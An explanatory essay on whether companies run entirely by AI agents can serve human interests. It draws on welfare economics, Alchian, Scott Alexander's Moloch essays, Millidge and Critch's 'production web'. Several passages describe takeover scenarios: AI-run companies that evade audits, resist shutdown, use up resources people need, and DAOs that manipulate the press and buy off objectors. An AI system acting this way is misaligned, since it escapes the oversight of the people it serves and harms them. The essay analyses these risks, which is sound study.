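# Companies run entirely by AI agents: whether they can serve human interests, and what competition among them does

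## What an AI-run company is, and how markets are supposed to keep companies useful

An AI-run company is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) agents make all the operating and management decisions, even if people own it or do some of its physical work. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, forms a plan and carries it out with little supervision, making purchases and contracts along the way. Developers have tried this with small businesses, and some have more ambitious goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, cites OpenAI's five stages of AI development, in which the third stage is agents that act for a user over several days and the fifth is systems that function as whole organisations.

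Economists have long asked whether a company that seeks only profit will produce what people value. Their standard answer is that under competition, a company earns money only by offering buyers something they want at a price its rivals cannot beat. They worked out this answer and its well-known exceptions for companies staffed by people, so the prospect of AI-run companies is a reason to re-examine both.

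### Who decides in a company

Large companies are usually organized as corporations. Hadfield and Koh call the corporation a legal fiction, an artificial person created by corporate law that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Real people stand behind it in layers. The owners, or shareholders, put up the money, receive the profit and elect a board of directors. The board sets the general course and appoints the top managers. The managers choose products, prices and suppliers and hire the staff, who do the work. At every layer, people delegate tasks to others who have more time or know the job better. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that a delegate needs some freedom to be useful, but that this freedom causes trouble when the delegate's goals differ from those of the person who gave the task.

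AI agents can take over any of these layers. They can replace only the staff, with human managers still directing the work. They can also replace the managers, while a human board sets the aims, reads the reports and keeps the power to stop the system. Or they can make all the decisions, including what to make and what to charge, while the owners only collect the profit. A company with a human board is still AI-run as long as the board leaves every operating and management decision to the agents. A board that vetoes products or adjusts prices is managing the company. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, since agents may make thousands of decisions a day and a board that approves them in bulk exercises little judgment of its own.

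In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies pass through these degrees roughly in order. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032. Their human boards act much as managers do, and most of these companies are gimmicks. Automated management spreads in the following years. The dates are guesses, but the story separates replacing workers from replacing managers, two changes that people tend to merge when they talk about "companies without employees". The trade publication Reworked also distinguishes between an automated business, where software performs tasks that people designed, and a "zero-human" company, where AI chooses the tasks.

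A company can employ people and still be AI-run, because the definition depends on who chooses the product, the price, the suppliers and the workers. The agents may hire a driver to deliver parcels, an electrician to repair servers or a person to open a bank account. These workers carry out decisions the agents have already made, and the agents can replace any who leave. Workers can still refuse an order or report it to someone outside the company, and a company with no human workers lacks that check.

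How far owners will go in removing people depends partly on whether people or AI make fewer mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each member of a chain of decision-makers may correct errors or add new ones. The best arrangement puts last whoever has the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing one. At present that is likely to be a person, but better AI could reverse the order or make it efficient to leave people out. They also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which it was nearly optimal to let the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough. If such results carry over to business decisions, owners of competing companies who want profit all have a motive to take people out of the chain.

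### Two tests of alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what an AI system pursues and what someone wants from it. Korinek and Balwit noted that much of the literature is vague about who that someone is, and they distinguished two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. Both ideas also apply to companies. A company has *owner alignment* if it does what its owners intend. It has *social alignment* if its activity benefits the people it affects, including those who neither own it nor buy from it.

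In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, an AI system serves its owner but harms the public. A developer builds a recommendation model for a social network and gives it the goal of maximising user engagement. The model does this but also sharply increases political polarisation, and the developer does not change course when he finds out. Korinek and Balwit then suppose that the developer is dismayed by the polarisation. The same model, with the same effects, now also fails at direct alignment (alignment with its owner), because the goal he gave it was narrower than what he wanted. Direct alignment therefore depends on the owner as much as on the model, and an owner who does not mind the side effects is easier to satisfy.

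*Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) warns of "algorithmic corporations" that exploit labour and manipulate prices for shareholder value. Such companies are aligned with their owners but misaligned with society. Better engineering of the agents would not fix this problem and might make it worse. Davis looks to governments for a solution, and thinks they already have the tools.

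Owner alignment is not easy to secure either. The owner has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agents and get them to carry it out, and a mistake at any step is enough to spoil the result. She also cannot simply inspect the agents to learn their goals, because current training methods leave those goals partly hidden.

Social alignment raises a different difficulty because society has no single list of preferences to check a company against. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general procedure, short of dictatorship, turns individuals' rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, limited to judgments on which people broadly agree, such as that it is better to save lives than not to. They call a system socially misaligned if it acts against this ranking. Ordinary competition passes this test because,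 although a company that wins customers with a better product harms its rival and sometimes puts it out of business, most societies accept this harm because consumers gain.

### How profit, price and entry serve buyers

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that traders who intend only their own gain end up promoting the interest of others. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 5 for a loaf of bread that costs 3 to make, including a normal return on the baker's money. A baker without rivals can charge close to 5. That profit attracts a second baker, who charges 4.50 and takes the customers. The first cuts the price to 4, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 3, where a further cut would mean a loss. The buyer now pays 3 for bread worth 5 to her, a gain of 2, even though the bakers sought only their own profit.

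The same process determines what bakers make. If a loaf costs 3 to make and nobody will pay more than 2 for it, its baker stops making it or goes out of business. If people come to prefer rye, the price of rye bread rises, and bakers who have never met these customers start baking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) distinguishes two arguments here. The first is that prices carry scattered information about what people want and how scarce it is, which no central planner could gather. The second is that the prospect of gain gives people a reason to act on that information. Both arguments depend on a competitive market, with enough sellers and free enough entry that no single seller sets the price.

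Economists later made Smith's claim precise in the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to the theorem, if every buyer and company pursues its own interest and takes prices as given, and prices have adjusted until supply equals demand for every good, then the outcome is Pareto optimal. This means no feasible change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem also requires that nobody's production or consumption directly affects third parties, that buyers and sellers have equal access to information, and that there is a market for everything people care about.

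*Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives a short proof for an economy made up only of companies. Let *p* be the list of prices, all positive, and *y* a company's list of outputs and inputs, with inputs as negative numbers, so that the company's profit is *p · y*. Suppose every company has chosen its most profitable plan, but another set of plans would give the economy more of one good without less of another or more use of any input. Because all prices are positive, the other set is worth more in total, so at least one company must earn more under it than under its present plan. This contradicts the assumption that every company has already chosen its most profitable plan, so no such improvement exists.

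The proof doesn't depend on who runs a company. All it assumes about a company is that it chooses the most profitable plan at the going prices, which an AI agent can do at least as well as a human manager. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to expect AI-run companies to serve buyers worse than companies with people in them. Any such reason has to come from the theorem's conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes never strictly hold in practice. Even if they did hold, Pareto optimality is a modest standard, since an economy can meet it while some of its members starve.

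### Four ways the tie between profit and benefit fails

An **unpriced harm**, which economists call a negative externality, is harm that a company does to others without paying for it. Suppose a baker finds a way to make the same loaf for 2 instead of 3. If the saving comes from a better oven, competition drives the price down to 2, the buyer's gain rises from 2 to 3, and everyone can be pleased. If the saving comes from burning cheap fuel whose smoke does 3 of harm to the neighbours for every loaf, the price still falls to 2 and the buyer still gains 3, but the neighbours lose 3, so the total gain per loaf drops from 2 to 0. Buyers at the till can't tell the two cases apart. A baker who keeps the old process because she dislikes the smoke spends 3 on each loaf and sells it for 2, so she must switch or close.

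Arthur Pigou proposed the first of two classic remedies, a tax equal to the harm. A tax of 3 raises the cost of the smoky loaf to 5, so the clean loaf wins back the market at 3. Ronald Coase argued that clear legal rights can achieve the same result if bargaining costs nothing. If the neighbours have a right to damages, the smoky baker must pay them 3 per loaf and gives up the process. If the baker has a right to emit smoke, the neighbours can pay him to stop. The clean process costs him 1 more per loaf and spares them 3, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both sides better off. This might work with one baker and one neighbour, but bargaining is slow and expensive with many people on both sides, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Coase's solution reaches most real cases.

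**Buyers who cannot judge quality.** Competition rewards sellers for what buyers believe they are getting. Suppose a baker can make a poorer loaf for 2 that looks exactly like the good one but would be worth only 3 to a buyer who knew what was in it. Once buyers learn that they cannot tell the loaves apart, they refuse to pay more than the poor one is worth. The poor loaf sells at 2, its buyer gains 1 instead of 2, and the good loaf disappears, although people would gladly pay its cost if they could recognise it. Sellers may also try to change what buyers want. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics includes this among the common objections to the theorem: advertising creates the preferences that the theory takes as given, in which case it is unclear what satisfying them proves.

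**Market power.** A seller with no rivals, or with rivals who have learned not to undercut it, can hold the price above cost. If a loaf costs 3 to make and every buyer values it at 5, a price just under 5 only moves the gain of 2 from the buyers to the baker. Usually, though, some buyers value the loaf less. If a smaller group values it at 4, the baker earns more by charging 5 than by charging everyone 4, so that group goes without bread that would have cost 3 to make. Some markets tend towards market power on their own. Digital services often become more useful to each customer as others join, so the largest seller keeps its lead without being much better than the rest.

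**Unequal spending power.** A person's wants count in a market only as much as she can spend. If a bakery sells bread at 3 a loaf, a hungry person with 1 to spend gets none, while a rich man willing to pay 4 to feed his ducks gets a loaf. This can be efficient in the theorem's sense, since giving the loaf to the hungry person would make the rich man worse off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics treats the neglect of distribution as the theorem's most troubling aspect and gives the example of production weighted towards luxuries for the rich, with little food, housing or medical care for the poor. The standard reply is a second theorem, which shows that, under stricter assumptions, a government can reach almost any efficient outcome by first transferring purchasing power and then letting the market work. This reply depends on a government making the transfers, because even fierce competition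 among sellers will not make them.

### What leaves with the people

The people in a company have consciences and neighbours, get tired, talk to each other slowly, and spend their wages. Each of these facts relates to one of the four failures.

The absence of human employees looks most dangerous when harm is unpriced. According to Korinek and Balwit, social norms act on corporations only indirectly, through their employees, who do sometimes press a company to drop a practice they think unethical. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI together with the institutions that use it, describes companies' need for people as a restraint on activity that is detached from human well-being, such as zero-sum financial speculation, or hostile to it, such as addictive products. This restraint cannot be very strong, since companies full of people developed the speculation and the products.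 In the bakery example, one baker's scruples cost her 1 per loaf and she then lost her business, which suggests that conscience restrains a competitive market only where nearly everyone in the trade shares it. But Korinek and Balwit also suggest imposing norms directly on AI systems, and they note that checking an algorithm for biased lending is easier than checking the separate judgements of many loan officers.

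AI agents that compare products for their users have lower search costs than human shoppers and may be better informed, and Hadfield and Koh expect either advantage to sharpen competition. Agents that buy on people's behalf will sometimes choose wrongly, but in a large market independent, unbiased mistakes cancel out, so prices still reflect what people want. Mistakes in the same direction do not cancel out, so if shopping agents were biased towards one marketplace, or a seller learned to manipulate them, companies responding to their purchases would produce the wrong things.

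AI agents could increase market power by making large companies easier to run. Economists have long argued that the cost of coordinating people and getting them to work in the firm's interest limits a firm's size. AI agents exchange information almost instantly, and a designer can in principle build them without a dislike of work. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Lower search costs for buyers tend to reduce market power, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

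The loss of spending power is the failure that any single company can control least. Bakeries sell to people who can pay, and most people get their money from wages. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, and if only a few companies do this, the staff find other work. If most do, Korinek and Balwit expect lower wages and greater inequality, and in the extreme case a society that has to find another source of income for people whose labour is no longer needed. Companies could by then be making bread more cheaply than ever, but only people who still had money could buy it.

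The first welfare theorem leaves out the people who work in companies, so it cannot show which of the four failures would grow, shrink or stay the same if no person worked in the company. Answering that question takes models and experiments.

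## Early arguments, 1950 to 2017: does competition remove every aim but profit?

The proof of the welfare theorem assumes that every company chooses its most profitable plan. Many managers have other aims, and those who want the most profit rarely know how to get it. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could drop the assumption and keep most of their predictions, because the market selects companies by their results. If he was right, an owner's instructions to an AI-run company matter less than they seem to. Companies with generous aims and companies with greedy ones must meet the same conditions to survive, so what matters is how generous a company can be while still meeting them.

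### Selection without intention

Alchian started from uncertainty. A manager comparing two plans faces overlapping ranges of possible results. If one plan has the higher average profit but could also lose far more money, she cannot choose between them simply by aiming to maximise profit. Maximising profit makes sense as a standard only afterwards, when everyone can see who earned most.

Companies that make a profit stay in business and companies that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for good planners. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, a different group would start moving, although nobody had changed route.

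He then assumed that managers act with some purpose. They copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common, such as a usual markup or level of advertising, and some of them copy badly and find something better by accident. Imitation thus works like heredity in biology, innovation like mutation, and profit like natural selection.

One of his examples is easy to apply to automation. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Companies that already used less labour have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average company ends up with fewer workers per machine. By the same reasoning, if AI agents became cheaper than human managers, the number of human managers would fall even if no owner ever dismissed one.

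Economists have often used Alchian's paper to justify treating companies as if they maximised profit. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read it roughly this way, and *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early work, finds that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation claim his support. But his condition for survival was a positive profit, which is a much weaker requirement than the highest possible profit. A company only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if none of them is doing as well as it could. It can therefore spend part of its margin on acting on its owner's scruples and survive for as long as no rival undercuts it.

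Luck also affects which companies survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. With one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence that it does anything well. Trial and error does not reliably lead to the best plan either, because conditions change between trials, so the manager cannot compare the results.

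Selection can also be slow. A company with a better method that grows 2% a year faster than its rivals needs about 230 years to go from 1% of the market to half of it. If it grows 20% a year faster, it needs about 25 years. Patents, licences and loyal customers can protect a company from selection altogether, a case Alchian did not discuss.

AI-run companies would probably speed up selection, because a company can copy a program instantly and exactly, whereas it copies a rival's management style slowly and with errors. However, if most companies run on the same few AI models, they may all behave alike, leaving few differences for selection to act on.

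### The fish farms

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) warned about the harm selection can do. Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for any system that all its members dislike but none can change alone. In one of his examples, a thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none makes a profit. If every farm pays $300 a month for a filter that stops its waste, each earns $700 a month.

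Then one owner switches his filter off. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699, so others copy him. If *k* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. Once 400 filters are off, the first owner to switch earns $600, less than he earned when everybody filtered. A voluntary pact fails because an owner earns the most by staying out of it while everyone else keeps it.

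The same formula shows when Alchian's test begins to matter. Until 700 filters are off, an owner who keeps hers on still makes a profit. Beyond that point she makes a loss and has to switch it off or close. Imitation therefore causes the early damage, and bankruptcy later removes any owners who still run their filters.

Alexander's general claim, quoted on the online forum LessWrong's page about the idea, is that competitors who sacrifice some other value for an advantage prosper, while those who refuse die out. In the end, everyone has the same relative position as before but is worse off. The claim applies only to values that put a competitor at a disadvantage. If customers pay enough extra for fish from clean water, even the most profit-minded owner on the lake will run her filter.

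Alexander also gave reasons why the world does not yet look like this. Competitors sometimes have resources to spare, and physical limits restrain them because overworked people produce little. Companies also have to please their customers, and governments can force everyone to keep a pact. He expected technology to weaken the first two restraints. An AI-run company has no human staff, who would be the most obvious victims of cruelty, so it also lacks the limit that their exhaustion would set.

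The standard economic argument is that companies need to please their customers. Alexander objected with a case in which coffee growers find a pesticide that raises their yields but makes coffee drinkers ill, and the drinkers don't know why. A reply titled *Moloch* points out that customers who learn about the pesticide can partly correct this by buying elsewhere. But if the pesticide harmed people who live beside the plantation and don't drink coffee, they couldn't respond this way, because they aren't customers.

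Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* rejects the assumption that everyone is wholly selfish and suggests that 95% selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. In the lake example, suppose each owner counts a dollar lost by another farm as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter then costs him about $51, made up of $1 of his own and $50 for the other 999 farms. He still switches it off, because that saves him $300. He would keep it on only if he counted other people's dollars at about 30 cents or more. If the filter cost $50, however, a 5% concern for others would save the lake, so mild goodwill can protect values when doing so costs little money.

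*Perfect Competition*, another reply, agrees that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one people compete on, but argues that real competition isn't perfect. Perfect competition requires identical products, free entry and exit, full information and costless transport, and even a farmers' market falls well short. The essay adds that producers with no margin stop maintaining their equipment or training successors, so the next shock ruins them. It concedes that a more static and technologically advanced world might have fewer such shocks, making Alexander's outcome more likely.

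It also makes a point in favour of AI-run companies. Extreme competition hurts sellers by leaving them nothing to spare, but buyers can still enjoy the cheap goods. A market with few or no human sellers could therefore be a very good way to make a simple product. Human bakers who compete until they only cover their costs lead hard lives, but AI-run bakeries in the same position would simply sell cheap bread, as long as people could afford it and could tell good bread from bad.

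### An economy without customers

Alexander next imagined an economy that had lost its human buyers as well. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who buys one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, each time because it is profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy grows quickly by every usual measure but makes nothing that people want.

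Alexander reduced this to a loop of two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Whether such a loop could grow depends partly on engineering. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 15 before it wears out, each generation can have 50% more robots than the last. If it mines enough for only 9, the loop shrinks unless someone outside pays to keep it going. A real loop would also need energy, land and thousands of other parts, and he did not claim to know whether a whole economy could run as a closed loop.

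He then argued against his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a person, and nobody has a reason to fund a group of companies that sell only to each other. Ownership should lead back to people in the same way. Someone might set up an automated charity that funds mathematics forever, but if it held 0.1% of the money, it would direct only about 0.1% of the economy.

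The remaining possibility is that a company a hundred steps away from any consumer might serve people badly by accident, if each step distorted their wishes a little. If each step preserved 99% of the match with what consumers want, about 37% would be left after a hundred. Alexander mentioned two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. But ordinary markets correct many such errors, because a supplier whose product does not help its customer loses the sale.

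The point about ownership is weaker than the point about sales. Shareholders benefit from a company only if it pays them or if they can sell their shares to someone who expects to be paid. Companies that reinvest everything grow faster than equally good companies that pay dividends, so selection could favour those whose human owners receive nothing for a very long time. In Andrew Critch's 2021 "production web" scenario, a series of ordinary business decisions leads to a similar economy without any accident.

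Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of advanced AI, describes a bleaker outcome, a society with great wealth and technical skill but no conscious beings left to benefit. Bostrom compares it to a Disneyland without children. In Alexander's economy, people may still be alive but have little influence over what it makes. Bostrom's outcome also depends on whether machines can have experiences. If AI agents could enjoy their wealth, someone would benefit, although people might be no better off.

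A commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay doubted that anyone could replace the consumer, arguing that even if machines made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million very rich people would own the first successful AIs and would still want things. This is a good reason to expect some human demand to survive. But an economy that served only those owners would have owner alignment without social alignment.

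### Are corporations already misaligned machines?

Two science-fiction writers argued in December 2017 that something like this had already happened. Charles Stross's talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!* described corporations as old, slow artificial intelligences that pursue narrow goals at the expense of the people around them. Ted Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* discussed a hypothetical AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already pursued growth this way. He wrote that the people who run them can ask whether the goal makes sense, but the market does not reward them for doing so.

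The analogy leaves out what holds ordinary corporations back. Their staff may refuse an order or report it, and courts can fine the company and imprison its managers. Corporations are also not very good at pursuing their goals. In Alchian's account, managers copy each other, guess and get lucky, unlike a machine that finds the best route to a fixed goal.

An AI-run company would have few or no such staff, and its incompetence would protect people less as the agents improved. Courts could still take its money and property, but the threat of prison would deter no one inside it.

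Slate Star Codex describes a case in which even control over property fails. Someone writes a ride-hailing program that takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays strangers to supply its computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running for as long as drivers and passengers used it. Most companies are easier for a government to reach because they need premises, bank accounts or deliveries. Scott Alexander worried more broadly that an AI would treat each rule as an obstacle to its goal, and that a clever enough AI would always find a way round.

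The economist Robin Hanson had taken nearly the opposite view in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post. He argued that someone who has to move to another country looks for a place where she can trade to her advantage and where the law protects her from theft and violence, rather than one whose inhabitants share her values. He thought people should judge future machines the same way and care most about whether they keep the law. The machines would also need law to keep the peace among themselves, so if they attacked people's property they could endanger rules they relied on.

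Hanson's argument works best when one set of rules protects everyone. But law can treat groups differently, and many past societies enforced contracts among free people while denying slaves any property. AI-run companies might likewise keep strict rules for dealing with each other and looser ones for dealing with people, particularly if they could influence legislation, as some companies already do through human lobbyists.

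### Competition as a source of cooperation

In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge answered Alexander in a keynote at a San Diego workshop about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do). He agreed that competition among large numbers of AIs might be severe, but doubted that it would destroy every value. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no one type has replaced the rest. When one type spreads, other types gain more from countering it, and its advantage shrinks.

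Diversity among plankton is weak evidence about kindness, so Millidge's case rests mainly on human beings. He argued that their values also came out of hard competition, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection keeps people helping each other, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism. Machines under similar pressure might arrive at similar values. On Alexander's lake, this would mean that the owners fine anyone who switches off his filter. Any fine above $299 a month would be enough if they could detect the cheat and make him pay.

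Millidge listed six conditions for this process. The first is **roughly equal power**. AI-run companies in a competitive market could meet it, and even the strongest company might be weaker than all its rivals together. But Millidge expected AI to remove the coordination problems that have limited the size of empires, because a ruler that can send out copies of itself doesn't need generals, who might rebel. The same change could let one company outgrow all the others combined. A single customer has never been as powerful as a large company. People make up the difference through courts, governments and joint action, so their position depends on keeping control of those.

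The second condition is **gains from trade**. AI-run companies that buy parts and services from one another meet it, though Millidge warned that agents with a single fixed goal would find less to exchange than people, who want many things. Companies and people can gain from each other as long as people have money, skills or permissions to offer. Cooperation among sellers can also hurt people directly, as when bakeries stop undercutting each other. Economists call this collusion, and it meets most of Millidge's conditions well.

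Cooperation also requires some way to stop cheating and deception. Millidge thought AIs might manage this far better than people do, because they could inspect each other's code and internal states. Rival companies would first have to agree to open their systems, and they might refuse in order to protect trade secrets. Inspection between companies and people would mostly run one way, because a company can study its customers' data but customers cannot see what its agents are aiming for.

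**Memory and reputation** matter because cheating pays best between strangers who will not meet again. Suppose an honest deal earns a company 3, and cheating earns it 5 but ends all further deals with the other side. If the chance of another deal is *d* each time, honesty earns 3/(1 − *d*) on average, which is at least 5 when *d* is 0.4 or more. That chance is far above 0.4 for two AI-run companies that trade daily, but far below it for a company that sells someone a single funeral or house. Cheating then earns the company more, unless other buyers hear how it behaved. Buyers can learn this from public reviews and complaints, if they can trust them.

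The fifth condition, **good communication**, again favours AI agents, which could pass their internal states to each other directly, while people have to explain themselves in words. Millidge suggested that brain-computer interfaces might one day let people take part in such cooperation on better terms. Until then, people would probably take part through AI agents of their own, and would need those agents to be loyal.

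The last condition is **limited computing power**, and it may be the hardest for advanced AI to meet. Millidge described moral rules, such as the ban on stealing, as shortcuts for creatures that cannot calculate in each case whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that could do the calculation would not need the rule. It might still cooperate nearly all the time, but it would stop whenever it expected to gain more by not cooperating. Companies of similar ability could expect this of each other and prepare for it, but such a company could easily exploit a person who trusts by habit.

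One commenter on the talk doubted that high intelligence was necessary for this. People often drop learned habits that stop being useful, and an agent that learned to cooperate only because it was useful could stop just as quickly. On this view, lasting friendship requires an agent that cares about the friend for her own sake. Another commenter pointed out that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that other species have fared badly under it.

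Others saw no reason why a cooperative society of machines would include people at all. Millidge's argument therefore gives better grounds to expect order among AI-run companies than to expect them to treat people well. He did not claim to have a full answer to this objection, but his main suggestion was to give as many AIs as possible values that overlap with human ones from the start, so that they would have reason to band together against any that lacked such values.

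## The production web, 2021: can every company be aligned and the outcome still be bad?

Millidge hoped that people would be safer if many AIs held values close to their own. In March 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, had already doubted that good individual machines would be enough. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes an economy in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the companies in this story must be failing their shareholders, and that companies that served them well would avoid this outcome. If Christiano is right, owner alignment would be most of what is needed to keep people alive, whereas Critch's view implies that humanity could die out even if nearly every company had it.

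### From management software to a closed economy

The story starts with a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Several technology companies build it into software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle disputes without them. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind, so other companies adopt the software too, and in some of them it replaces the chief executive.

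The most automated companies reply faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. They begin to trade with one another, first in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers then join them, using robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies form the *production web*, a trading network that needs no input from people. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

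For a long time people benefit, because they can buy a great wealth of goods cheaply. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would have audited. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only keep them content. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies either, because competition policy in the story is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are better off. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

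In 2016, Alexander doubted that anyone would fund a group of companies that sold only to each other. In Critch's story, nobody has to. Each company starts with human customers and switches to automated suppliers because they are faster and cheaper, and the network becomes self-sufficient as a side effect. Whether a real network could become self-sufficient is still partly an engineering question, as it was for Alexander's steel and mining robots.

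Critch told four versions of the story. In the second, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep the companies' business, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Countries that ask for less attract more companies, and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Some people want the production web shut down, but governments see no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

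The fourth version takes little more than a year. An imaginary company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away automated bargaining software to encourage trade in it. Developers use the software to set up decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and carry out their own contracts. Five exist on day 30 and dozens on day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One runs anonymous news sites that publish true information, chosen to push companies into deals. Another builds free houses, first 10,000 a day and later 100,000, and homeowners who might have objected to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. In the second year, three DAOs start to cover the earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and adds five more a day until its materials run out. If materials never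 ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, so the DAOs would be competing with people for land and materials almost at once.

In all four versions, automation increases and human control decreases. The companies in each version appear to maximise production, but their real objectives are large networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business and that nobody can read. This detail matters for Christiano's reply.

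### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch called the pattern behind the four versions a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and he catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times and the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

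Such a process needs something that keeps bringing it back on course, which Critch called a control loop. The friends' wish to stay together does this on the walk, and competition does it in the production web, because slow producers lose business to fast ones, whoever they are. An observer who understands the loop can predict that companies will automate both management and engineering, even if the observer doesn't know which they will automate first.

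Alchian had already shown that markets can select companies without anyone intending the result. Critch's post mainly adds a claim about remedies. If a regulator closes the most harmful company in the web, its customers move to the next supplier, which expands and does much the same. The same thing happens if engineers repair the company's agents so that they care about people, but the repair makes the company slower. Critch therefore wanted work on the conditions under which all the companies interact, such as weaker pressure to produce and ways of dealing with each other that reward cooperation. He thought improving individual agents was also valuable, and arguably just as necessary. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

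A second example in the post is about war. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction kills everyone. In another, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate and the malfunctioning system gives them false information, so everyone still dies. Having a person make the decision changes little if that person has to act on the same information under the same orders. A human manager who must approve whatever keeps the company level with its rivals would be in a similar position.

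The concept describes a pattern but doesn't measure its strength. For example, friends on their way to a restaurant will turn round if it has closed. Showing that competition is robust in Critch's sense would require evidence that a company loses a lot of business to rivals when it protects people. Many robust processes also protect people. Critch pointed to organisations with very good safety records, whose routines keep working when staff come and go, and he endorsed a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

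Later writers have mostly used the idea to classify risks. In 2023, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a taxonomy that sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable, with a category for cases in which responsibility is too diffuse to hold anyone accountable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that includes the production web among its scenarios, separates misuse and misaligned AI from "systemic" risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. It makes these distinctions because each cause calls for a different kind of intervention. But defining a category for such harm does not prove that the production web belongs in it, and Christiano thought it did not.

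### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Christiano accepted much of the story. He expected a company that served its shareholders faithfully to be fully automated too, to trade in the same network, and to produce about as efficiently as any other. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition may force companies to produce and save a great deal, but it does not determine what happens to the proceeds, which shareholders could spend on food, houses or clean air.

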